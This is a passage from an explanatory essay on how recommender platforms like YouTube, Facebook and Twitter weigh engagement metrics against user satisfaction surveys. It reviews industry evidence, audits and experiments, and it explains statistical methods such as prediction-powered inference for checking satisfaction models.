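The gold model also provided more reliable labels than users can. It was consistent, it returned every label requested, and its scoring standard did not change with the content it was shown. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the gap between labels and what people really want. Because of that gap, users' survey answers could keep improving after their welfare had begun to fall, without the platform noticing.

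Even a clear peak in survey answers can have a cause other than overoptimisation. For example, EASQ's rankings got worse when the weight on its preference loss was too high, and Kuaishou's researchers attributed this to weaker learning from behaviour. To tell the two explanations apart, a platform could compare the predicted and actual answers at each weight. If predictions continue to rise while answers fall, the ranker is exploiting the model's errors, whereas if both fall, the ranker has become worse at finding what people like.

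## What platforms found when engagement and surveys diverged

Nobody outside a platform can track a recommender's proxy and gold score at every step, as researchers can when they optimise language models, so the public evidence comes from four weaker kinds of source. Company statements explain goals but contain few numbers. Internal documents contain real test results, but leakers and journalists chose what to publish. Audits compare what a feed shows with what users say they want, without changing the feed. Experiments can establish cause and effect, but outsiders can run them only on the parts of a service they can alter, such as the feed in a desktop browser.

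### YouTube's changes of objective

Until March 2012, YouTube suggested videos that were good at attracting clicks. It then began to favour those that would add most to a viewer's total watch time, including time spent on later videos, and afterwards extended this to search results. In *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that the old system had rewarded videos that people clicked on and then abandoned. It described the early results as "less clicking, more watching" and took the extra watching as a sign that viewers were happier.

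In its 2021 account of the change, YouTube adds that views immediately fell by 20%. Views and watch time had moved in opposite directions, and the company had to choose between them. Watch time was the sensible choice, since someone who leaves a video after five seconds probably didn't want it, but neither measure shows how satisfied viewers were.

About five years later, in January 2017, YouTube began using a survey of nearly 10% of its users to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had seen recently. In a 2017 news report carried by Arab News, the YouTube engineer Jim McFadden says he had the idea after watching a speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace and realising that the company's data didn't show how much he had liked it. One version of the survey asked people to rate a video from the past week on a five-step scale, from "one of the best" down to "one of the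 worst". YouTube also gave less weight to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in its recommender, because people press them for different reasons.

It is unclear when, or whether, satisfaction became YouTube's main goal. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", but according to the 2017 report the chief goal was still to maximise viewing time. In 2019 YouTube described a move from views to satisfaction without mentioning the years in which it ranked for watch time. That year, Fortune reported that the company had adopted two internal metrics, total time on the site and "quality watch time".

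In its latest statement, YouTube names long-term user value as the objective. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports a September 2026 interview in which Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, says that no metric indicates value well on its own. His example is a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes, as Priya did with the actor video, and he says surveys help separate time spent from satisfaction. YouTube published no data with the interview.

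These accounts show that YouTube came to distrust clicks and then watch time, but they don't show how much satisfaction improved at either step.

YouTube also found that viewers can be satisfied with videos that mislead them. Cristos Goodrow, who led the work on recommendations, said in 2017 that some people would report high satisfaction with a video claiming that the moon landing was a hoax, and the system would then recommend it more widely. YouTube responded by letting other judgements overrule the surveys. Trained evaluators now assess whether videos are misleading or harmful, and a model extends their assessments to the rest of the site. After YouTube began demoting such "borderline" videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching recommended ones from channels they didn't subscribe to.

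YouTube says its surveys show that borderline videos satisfy only a very small share of viewers. The problem remains, because a personalised ranker will identify those viewers and recommend the videos to them.

In another demotion, YouTube lowered the ranking of sensational, tabloid-style videos. Cunningham and colleagues cite an account by Goodrow, in a book by the investor John Doerr, that watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. YouTube's later account, from 2021, says that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. A company that decided after two or three weeks would have abandoned a change that later increased watching.

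### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would change its News Feed to be more about connecting with people and "less about consuming media in isolation" (Mosseri, 2018, *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*). Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he was changing product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). In a passage quoted by TechCentral, he said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable.

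Axios' *Facebook chooses friends over publishers* (2018) reported that Facebook would move away from time spent as a measure of success and focus on engagement such as comments. The stated goal was closer to users' welfare than before, but Facebook still needed something it could count, and the new measure was another behavioural proxy.

Time on Facebook fell by 50 million hours a day, but Inverse reports that this happened in the last quarter of 2017, because the feed showed fewer videos. The January announcement came later, so it can't have caused the drop.

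The best-known evidence on what followed comes from internal documents. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes an email that Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, sent to Facebook in the autumn of 2018. He complained that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were the ones that spread. A post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while posts about self-care and animals had trouble reaching anyone. A formula that rewards comments will reward quarrels between strangers as much as conversations between friends unless its designers make it treat them differently.

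Facebook's own researchers reached a similar conclusion, writing that the changes were making the News Feed "an angrier place", according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2021). News Media Alliance's *The Facebook Files Reveal Direct Knowledge of Harmful Policies and Practices* quotes a memo that described misinformation, toxicity and violent content as "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts. The alliance is a publishers' lobby with an interest in the dispute, but the quoted words are Facebook's. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company's ranking changes were not to blame for the world's divisions.

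Facebook's surveys found that the new ranking had little or no effect. In a 2018 test that kept some users on the old ranking, the new one increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. Other large surveys about satisfaction with the feed and its relevance found effects that were barely significant or not significant.

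The memos and the surveys can both be right. Most people's feeds may have improved slightly, with more posts from friends, while political and reshared posts became angrier. The test also couldn't detect changes in what publishers produced, because those changes reached both groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishers respond to the new formula by writing more angry posts, which raises the share of angry posts in everyone's feed from 10% to 15%. The new ranking then adds one more percentage point for the people who have it. The test compares 16% with 15% and measures a one-point difference, although the true increase for people with the new ranking is six points.

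Facebook later reversed part of the change. In 2021, for political posts, it removed the weight it had given to predicted comments and shares.

### Demoting posts that are "bad for the world"

Facebook also asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. In an internal analysis from 2020, the top 1–2% of posts by reach got more "bad for the world" answers than average and fewer "good for the world" ones. The result alarmed some employees, but ranking for engagement isn't necessarily the cause, since upsetting news could be reshared widely under any ranking.

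The New York Times reported in November 2020 that a Facebook team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and tested a feed that demoted them. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. An internal summary read, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried a version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. Facebook adopted this version, which left a greater number of objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce sessions.

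This is the clearest public case of a platform that had a survey-based model and limited its use to protect retention. It is weaker evidence that users preferred the original feed. People might open Facebook less because they miss the posts, or because they no longer feel compelled to check on an argument. The drop might also have reversed over time, as YouTube's did after it demoted tabloid videos.

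A conflict with retention is also less surprising for this question than for one about satisfaction, because a user can enjoy a post and still think it is bad for the world. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality posts, such as clickbait, from sensitive ones, such as abuse or hyper-partisan politics. He says demoting low-quality posts usually increases long-term retention, while demoting sensitive posts often reduces it. Posts that people call bad for the world probably include both kinds.

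Facebook and YouTube disagree about how engaging borderline material is. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come closer to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". YouTube says it has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and notes that flat-earth videos get fewer views than other videos about the shape of the Earth. The companies may disagree partly because they measure engagement differently, since a post can draw many comments from a small audience.

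### An audit of Twitter's feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (published in PNAS Nexus in 2025), asked Twitter users about the posts that the ranking chose for them. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 806 American users over about two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

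For every tweet, they reported the emotions they saw in it, the emotions it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Author seems angry | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

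Political tweets in the engagement feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 standard deviations each), and left readers with a worse opinion of their political opponents (0.17). The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the tweets' content.

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking chose to chronological ones, so the last row of the table is less damning than summaries of this study often suggest. For political tweets, however, they preferred the chronological ones. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random tweet from the engagement feed would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52% of the time, or about 45% of the time for political tweets. Readers felt happier with the engagement-ranked tweets, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

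Milli and colleagues rely on Twitter's own tests to show that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the site. Their audit didn't measure engagement itself.

#### Ranking by stated preference

The researchers also built an alternative feed from the answers. Each tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, −1 if they didn't and 0 if they were indifferent. The feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, with ties broken at random. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and more happiness.

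The drawback of ranking by stated preference is that people liked hearing from their own side. Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. Hostility fell because the feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed also didn't significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with the engagement feed. An earlier Facebook study found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group, but it defined groups by race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be a more deliberate preference, so asking people to reflect doesn't remove it.

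When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side didn't rise. The tie-breaking rule has such a large effect because a three-point scale leaves many of the twenty tweets tied. The researchers, not the users, made the value judgement behind this rule.

A real platform would find it harder to produce these gains because it would have to predict people's answers, while the alternative feed used their actual ones. One platform's predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers. If ratings and predictions were normally distributed, choosing tweets by such predictions would improve the average rating about a fifth as much as choosing them by actual answers. Participants at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe also said that the same prediction model could perform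 differently on posts about cats and posts about politics, so a platform might need extra survey answers about political posts. But a platform can choose from far more than twenty posts, and could look for civil ones from the other side.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users as a whole, and rating tweets one by one is unlike scrolling. The audit also covers a single moment, before the site became X and changed its ranking.

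A newer audit of X scored posts and users' broader values on the Schwartz scale, a standard psychological measure of values such as openness to change. Stanford University (2026) reports that posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the For You feed than posts in line with them. Posts from accounts that people followed did reflect their values, according to the study as quoted by 404 Media, so the mismatch arose in the ranking. The researchers built a browser extension that re-ranks the feed by the user's stated values, but warn that it might only echo personal tastes. A mismatch in values is weaker evidence of dissatisfaction than a direct answer about a post, since people may have good reasons to read things they disagree with.

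### Experiments on other people's platforms

An audit shows what a feed selects, but only an experiment can show what happens when the feed changes. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the largest independent one. Their browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned people at random to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives:

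- **Uprank Bridging** promoted posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also demoted insults, moral outrage and the like.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both sides would find valuable.
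- **Add News** inserted articles from credible and politically varied news outlets.

The study measured behaviour and survey answers for the same people, which makes it unusually relevant here. The results, averaged over the five alternatives, point in different directions:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.2 minutes a day |
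| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Hostility between parties (index) | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Reported experiences on social media (index) | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Wellbeing | No significant effect |

The index of experiences combines four questions about the past two weeks, and a lower score means worse experiences. Two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, account for most of the fall (−0.068 and −0.064). Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that news can be depressing, that being contradicted can be unpleasant, and that these rankers may have removed posts people valued. The ranker called Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced hostility between parties by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly worsening experiences.

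Survey outcomes can therefore conflict with one another as well as with engagement. Add News appeared to reduce hostility but worsen users' experiences, so a platform's decision to keep it would depend on which outcome it used. The evidence for worse experiences is somewhat stronger than the evidence for less hostility, which is significant only at the 5% level. If none of ten independent outcomes had changed, at least one would still pass that test about 40% of the time. Similar findings elsewhere make chance a less likely explanation. Stray and colleagues, whose own experiment reduced the gap in warmth between people's own party and the other by 1.5 points out of 100, cite a ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues that reduced it by 2.1 points.

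The extra time on X is surprising if X's ranking already maximises active time. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms aren't always on the Pareto frontier between social good and business value. The gain is small, though, and was measured only on desktop. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although dropout didn't differ between the groups.

Simply removing toxic posts has reduced engagement more clearly. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People saw fewer advertisements and spent less time on the sites, and their own posts became less toxic. In a separate survey experiment, they found evidence that toxic content makes people curious and that higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean higher welfare. Cunningham found an earlier version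 of the results odd because hiding the most toxic 7% of Facebook content seemed to reduce consumption by 20%, which would mean that people skipped almost two ordinary posts for every toxic one removed.

In a two-month experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network, users didn't have to give up enjoyment for a less divisive feed. According to Northwestern University (2026), its researchers compared a chronological feed, an engagement-ranked feed built to resemble those of X and Meta, and a feed that reduced the influence of very frequent posters and toxic posts. They analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The engagement feed amplified toxic and emotional posts and made politics seem more polarised. The third feed reduced divisive content. It also increased enjoyment, according to Kellogg Insight, the business school's magazine, though the university's headline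 claims only that it preserved enjoyment. However, the engagement feed was the researchers' imitation, and a commercial one with years of tuning and quality controls might have been harder to beat.

### The case for engagement

Engagement ranking has survived years of testing by companies with every reason to drop it if users left. In Lawfare, a group of people with long experience at large platforms argue that companies don't optimise for engagement alone, because a platform that wants to last has to stay healthy. The best summary of what those companies know is still the 2024 paper by Cunningham and colleagues. It came out of eight hours of discussion among 18 people, and it lists public evidence separately from what participants said:

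| Claim | Public evidence | Workshop testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking beats chronological ranking | Tests at Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, mainly of time spent and posts seen | Several platforms saw lower time spent and retention in chronological feeds for months or years |
| Quality signals raise long-term retention or activity | Facebook's two-year test and YouTube's tabloid demotion | Participants generally agreed |
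| Ranking by predicted survey answers raises retention | None that was clear in 2024 | At several platforms, at least one survey model correlated with long-term retention |

The public evidence that people use ranked feeds more is strong. An early Facebook test suggests that short experiments understate the effect, because time spent in a semi-chronological feed was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended.

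Less of the evidence about retention is public than the paper's summary implies. Time spent isn't retention, and Cunningham notes that Facebook's published tests didn't report the effect on daily active users. His own estimate, that engagement ranking raises daily active users by 1% to 9%, appears to rest on what he saw or heard in the industry. Cunningham and colleagues also credit YouTube's switch to watch time with a long-term increase in retention, but the YouTube post they cite reports only the 20% fall in views. The claim is probably true, since several competing companies reported the same pattern, but outsiders can't check the size of the effect.

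The evidence for surveys has improved since 2024. Meta's paper on its return question reports about 0.03% more sessions per user, and Kuaishou's EASQ raised a retention measure by about 0.04%. These results support the testimony that survey models can help retention. The gains are tiny beside the estimated benefit of engagement ranking, but the comparison is unfair because engagement ranking was measured against a feed with almost no ranking, while the survey models were measured against rankers that were already good.

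All of this is a case for engagement as one ingredient, since the ranked feeds in these tests weren't built on engagement alone.

### Why company papers report gains in both

Recent company papers rarely describe a conflict like the one in Facebook's leaked test. Meta's interest model raised high survey ratings and engagement by about 5% each, and EASQ raised both satisfied answers and watch time. Several reasons are possible, and they have different implications for a platform that wants to give surveys more weight.

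#### Real complementarity

Satisfied people may watch more and come back more often. A survey model can also identify videos that the old formula scored inaccurately, which helps the ranker find videos that do better on both engagement and surveys. This is plausible wherever the old weights were imperfect, and the extra time people spent on X in Stray and colleagues' experiment suggests that they sometimes are.

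A new system often changes more than the objective, as EASQ did by adding networks. If watch time rises only when the added networks are also trained on survey answers, the gain comes from the surveys.

#### Small changes

A ranker that already maximises watch time is like a walker at the top of a hill, where the ground is almost flat. A small step in any direction loses hardly any height. Suppose that giving satisfaction a weight of $w$ changes watch time by $-0.1w^2$ percent and satisfaction by $+0.5w$ percent:

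| Weight $w$ | Watch time | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.004% | +0.1% |
| 1 | −0.1% | +0.5% |
| 3 | −0.9% | +1.5% |

At the lowest weight, satisfaction seems to improve without reducing watch time, because the loss is too small for an ordinary test to detect. The trade-off becomes visible only at higher weights. This may be why Facebook's weaker demotion had no visible effect on sessions. But it can't explain why watch time would rise, unless the ranker wasn't already maximizing it.

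Testing several weights at once, including some the company would never launch, can show whether watch time and satisfaction conflict. If both keep rising over a wide range of weights, they are complementary in that range. If watch time peaks and then falls while satisfaction continues to rise, the published gains came from the part of the range where both were still rising.

#### Short tests

The EASQ test lasted seven days and the test of Meta's return question lasted 14. People may watch more and give better ratings at first because a changed feed feels fresh, so both gains could fade. In most of the known reversals, however, the benefits of favoring quality appeared only later. YouTube's demotion of tabloid content looked bad at three weeks but good at three months, and removing quality terms at Facebook looked good after a month but bad after two years. Short tests therefore seem as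 likely to hide the long-term benefits of satisfaction as to exaggerate them. Keeping a random group on the old ranker for six to twelve months, and surveying both groups throughout, would show which happens more often.

#### Publishing only the successes

Companies choose which tests to write about, and a paper about a new ranker usually describes one that the company launched. Suppose that the true effects of proposed changes on engagement and satisfaction average zero and follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The share of changes that improve both is

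$$\frac14+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

If changes' effects on engagement and survey results are uncorrelated, a quarter of changes improve both. If the correlation is −0.5, the two effects usually conflict, but a sixth of changes still improve both. A company that tested 1,000 such changes would find about 167 that improved both, and if it published only those, readers would never see a conflict.

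Selection also inflates the published gains. Suppose a change truly raises retention by 0.1% and a test measures this with a standard error of 0.1%. The result will be significantly positive about 17% of the time, and in those cases the average estimate will be about 0.25%, two and a half times the true effect. Results that only just pass the test, like the rise in sessions from Meta's return question, are the most prone to this inflation. Running the winning version again on new users would give an unbiased estimate, as long as the company published the second result whatever it was.

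There is some reason to suspect that companies disclose their results selectively. Facebook's stronger "bad for the world" demotion became public through a leak, and YouTube's 2021 post gives the eventual gain from demoting tabloid videos but not the early loss. Stray and colleagues, who had committed to their main outcomes in advance, reported both better and worse results. But their rankers had a different purpose from a company's satisfaction model, so the contrast doesn't prove that companies hide conflicts between engagement and surveys.

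A complete list of a platform's tests, including abandoned ones, would settle much of this if it gave each test's effects on engagement, retention and survey answers, with standard errors. Researchers could then remove the shared noise and estimate how often the true effects conflict. Regulators or outside auditors could collect the list without publishing the details of each product. Companies could also register tests before running them, as Stray and colleagues did, so readers would know which results were never published.

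## Checking the system with fresh survey answers

Outsiders rarely see a platform's full test results, but the platform can check its own satisfaction model fairly easily. It has a prediction for every view and survey answers for a few, so it can use those answers to estimate how wrong the predictions are on average and correct the average prediction by that amount. There are too few answers to cover every video.

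### The prediction-powered estimate

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) turned this correction into a general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Let $m_i$ be the predicted answer for each of $N$ views, and suppose the platform also has real answers $y_j$ for a random sample of $n$ views. The estimate of average satisfaction is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-m_j)$$

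The first term is the mean prediction over all views, and the second is the mean residual over the surveyed views. On average, the predictions cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu]=\mathbb{E}[m]+\big(\mathbb{E}[y]-\mathbb{E}[m]\big)=\mathbb{E}[y]$$

This holds no matter how bad the model is. If it predicts 100% satisfaction for every video and true satisfaction is 65%, the mean residual is about −35 points and the estimate is about 65%. The formula is essentially doubly robust estimation for the case where every view has the same known chance of producing an answer.

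If the two terms come from separate samples, their variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y-m)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(m)}{N}$$

The second part is negligible with a billion views. Using the answers alone would give a variance of $\operatorname{Var}(y)/n$, so the predictions reduce the variance if the residuals vary less than the answers.

Suppose a platform has 400 answers with a standard deviation of 0.48, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.40. The standard error falls from $0.48/\sqrt{400}=0.024$ to $0.40/\sqrt{400}=0.020$. To get the original standard error of 0.024, the platform needs $400\times(0.40/0.48)^2\approx278$ answers, about 31% fewer.

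Even that saving requires a fairly good model. If the model is well calibrated, residuals of 0.40 imply a correlation of about 0.55 between predictions and answers. One platform reported a correlation of 0.2, which would save 4%, or 16 answers out of 400. When the satisfaction model is weak, the method is therefore useful mainly because the residuals show whether the predictions have drifted from the answers.

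Other fields have better predictors. In six applications, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed between 15% and 60% fewer labels to reach a statistically significant conclusion. For example, they needed 189 labelled galaxy images instead of 449, and 5,569 census records instead of 6,653. When they treated the predictions as real labels, the resulting intervals missed the true value.

### Tuning the weight on predictions

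Bad predictions can make the plain estimate less precise than one based on the answers alone. Suppose the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.30 and a correlation of only 0.2 with the answers. The residuals then have a standard deviation of 0.51, higher than the answers' 0.48.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) solve this in *PPI++* by giving the predictions a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}y_j+\lambda\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}m_j\right)$$

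With $\lambda=0$, this is the average answer, and with $\lambda=1$ it is the plain prediction-powered estimate. The bracket averages zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$. Its variance is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y)-2\lambda\operatorname{Cov}(y,m)+\lambda^2\operatorname{Var}(m)}{n}+\frac{\lambda^2\operatorname{Var}(m)}{N}$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

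$$\lambda^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,m)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(m)}$$

When $N$ is much larger than $n$, this is the slope from regressing answers on predictions, and the variance becomes $(1-\rho^2)\operatorname{Var}(y)/n$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between answers and predictions. In the example, $\lambda^*$ is 0.32 and the standard error with 400 answers is 0.0235, slightly below the 0.024 from answers alone. The platform has to estimate $\lambda^*$ from the same answers, so the guarantee that tuning never hurts is exact only for large samples.

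### When predictions rise faster than satisfaction

Suppose a platform launches a new ranker and gets these results:

| | Mean prediction | Mean residual | Estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old ranker | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| New ranker | 0.76 | −0.04 | 0.72 |

Predictions rose by 6 points, but satisfaction rose by only 2, so a team that looked only at predictions would report three times the true gain. The change still helped users, but if the ranker continues in the same direction, the residual could grow until it cancels the gain.

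Four hundred answers per ranker aren't enough to establish this. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.40, the difference between the two mean residuals has a standard error of 0.028, so a difference of 0.04 could easily be chance. Detecting it reliably takes about 1,600 answers per ranker. Confirming the 2-point gain in satisfaction takes about 6,300 per ranker, which means sending each ranker's users over 300,000 surveys at a 2% response rate. So a platform will often know that its predictions have become too optimistic before it knows whether users are better off.

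### Answers from the new ranker

The answers have to come from views that the new ranker chose. Suppose the model is accurate for most videos but overrates teasers, such as the video about the actor, by 20 points. If teasers were 1% of views under the old ranker, the mean residual was −0.002, too small to notice. If they are 20% of views under the new ranker, the mean residual is −0.04, even though the model's error on each kind of video hasn't changed.

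The platform could reweight old answers to match the new mix of videos. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to do this when the weights are known and people would still give the same answers about the same kinds of views. But only about four of 400 old answers would be about teasers, and each of those would have a weight of 20. By Kish's formula, the 400 reweighted answers would be about as informative as 86 unweighted ones. Reweighting also can't help with videos the old ranker never showed, or with users who enjoyed one teaser a week but are tired of ten a day.

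### Answers kept out of training

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the guarantee depends on making predictions independently of the answers used to check them. A model's residuals on its own training data can be misleadingly small. Fitting an ordinary logistic regression with an unpenalised intercept forces the mean residual on the training answers to be exactly zero. A platform that retrained such a model on this week's answers and then checked it on the same answers would always find a mean residual of zero, even if the problem remained.

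When there are so few answers, setting some aside loses useful data. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) propose a way to use every answer for both training and checking. The platform can divide its answers into, say, ten parts, train a model on nine and calculate residuals on the tenth, then repeat this for each part, so that no model is checked on its own training data. They found this consistently more precise than reserving some of the answers for training. All of a user's answers should go in the same part, because a model can learn how generously a particular person rates.

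Even a separate test set can overstate performance if a team repeatedly uses it to choose between versions of a ranker. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions and tests each on its own group of users, with a standard error of 2 points. On average, the version with the best result will look about 3.7 points better than it is. The team needs new answers to estimate that version's true performance, so some users' answers should stay out of both training and model selection.

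### Nonresponse and shared errors

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the answers are a random sample, though it makes no assumptions about the model. Suppose the residual averages +0.05 for light users and −0.05 for heavy users, and each group accounts for half of all views. If heavy users' share of the answers rises from 50% to 90%, the raw mean residual falls from 0 to −0.04, even though neither the model nor anyone's satisfaction has changed. Weighting the residuals by inverse propensity would bring the mean back to zero.

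Weighting doesn't help if people who feel cheated by a teaser ignore the survey. A second satisfaction model, like the one Google used for evaluation, doesn't help either if it learns from the same surveys. It can reveal that a ranker is exploiting errors specific to the first model, but not errors that both models learned from the surveys. To find those, the platform needs to collect answers in a different way, for example by following up with people who ignored the first survey.

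### Surrogates with a few real outcomes

In an A/B test, a surrogate index can replace the missing survey answers, but only under strong assumptions. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (Kallus and Mao, 2020) uses surrogates to supplement the real outcome instead of replacing it. The paper cites three heart drugs that American regulators approved because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. Later trials showed that the drugs increased deaths, and by one estimate there were 50,000 excess deaths in the United States.

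In a randomised test where everyone is equally likely to answer, a simple version of their approach is

$$\hat\tau=(\bar m_1-\bar m_0)+(\bar r_1-\bar r_0)$$

where $\bar m$ is the mean prediction for everyone in a group and $\bar r$ is the mean residual for those who answered. The first bracket is the surrogate index's estimate, and the second corrects it. In the earlier autoplay example, predictions from watch time implied that satisfaction would rise by 7.5 points, but it fell by 3. The residuals would average 10.5 points lower in the autoplay group, so the corrected estimate would be −3.

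The method needs the answers to be missing at random given the user's characteristics, group and behaviour, but it doesn't need Prentice's criterion. Including behaviour makes this assumption more plausible, since irritated people who ignore the survey may also skip videos or close the app. A platform can also choose whom to survey based on behaviour. Kallus and Mao give the example of a smoking study that tests more saliva samples from people who say they don't smoke, if the researchers suspect this group misreports more.

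They also derive the greatest precision that surrogates can add. Suppose the two groups are the same size, a share $r$ of people answer, and the change affects all kinds of users equally. If behaviour explains a share $R^2$ of the variation in answers that user characteristics leave unexplained, the variance falls by a share of

$$(1-r)\,R^2$$

With a 2% response rate, the saving in surveys is about 30% when $R^2$ is 31% and about 4% when $R^2$ is 4%, so weak surrogates save few surveys here too. If half of the people answered, the 30% saving would fall to about 15%, because the gain comes entirely from people whose behaviour is known but whose answers are missing.

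### Random surveys and surveys where the model is unsure

A platform can also get more from its survey budget by choosing which views to ask about. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) proposes collecting more labels where the model is likely to be wrong. If the platform gets an answer about view $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, it can use the doubly robust formula with $\pi_i$ as the propensity, which prevents bias from the uneven sampling. The part of the variance that depends on the sampling is proportional to the average of $e_i^2/\pi_i$, where $e_i$ is the typical size of the residual. For a fixed number of answers, this part is smallest when $\pi_i$ is proportional to $e_i$.

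For example, suppose that residuals have a typical size of 0.5 for half of the views and 0.2 for the other half. The best plan collects 71% of the answers from the first half. Now suppose that the true size is 0.5 everywhere, but the model overconfidently estimates 0.02 for the second half. The table shows how many answers each plan needs to match the precision of 1,000 answers collected at random.

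| Sampling plan | Model knows its errors | Model is overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Proportional to estimated error | 845 | 6,760 |
| Half random, half proportional | 886 | 1,271 |

Sampling by estimated error needs 15% fewer survey answers when the estimates are right, but almost seven times as many when they are badly wrong. The mixed plan keeps most of that saving while avoiding most of the extra answers.

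Zrnic and Candès tested the method on a Pew Research Center survey about the 2020 US election. To estimate approval of each candidate's political messaging, the method needed about 25% fewer answers than random sampling with the same predictions. Compared with using survey answers without predictions, it needed over 70% fewer answers for Donald Trump and over 85% fewer for Joe Biden. Their model used each person's political affiliation, which presumably predicts approval of a candidate far better than watch time predicts satisfaction with a video. When they trained the model on only ten answers, active sampling did worse than random sampling, but updating the model after every 100 answers fixed this.

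In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use an estimate of the model's errors to choose the mixture of random and active sampling. If that estimate is accurate and the sample is large, the results are at least as precise as those from random sampling. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) address the same weakness by learning a smooth rule that turns uncertainty scores into sampling probabilities.

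Recommenders have a particular reason to be cautious about choosing which views to survey by uncertainty, because rankers favour videos with confident predictions. Zrnic and Candès measure uncertainty for yes-or-no answers as $2\min(p,1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. This equals 1 for a video with a 50% chance of satisfying the user and 0.1 for one with a 95% chance. A platform that surveyed in proportion to this measure would ask about the first video ten times as often as the second, even though overrated videos tend to be concentrated among those with a 95% prediction. Most of the monitoring budget should therefore go to surveying random views, whose answers can also be used for questions that nobody had thought of when the survey went out.

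Response rates also affect how often to survey each person. If the budget limits the number of surveys sent and $r_i$ is the response propensity, the best probability of sending a survey is proportional to $e_i/\sqrt{r_i}$. With equal residuals, a platform should survey people who answer 1% of surveys twice as often as people who answer 4%.

### Long-lived comparison groups

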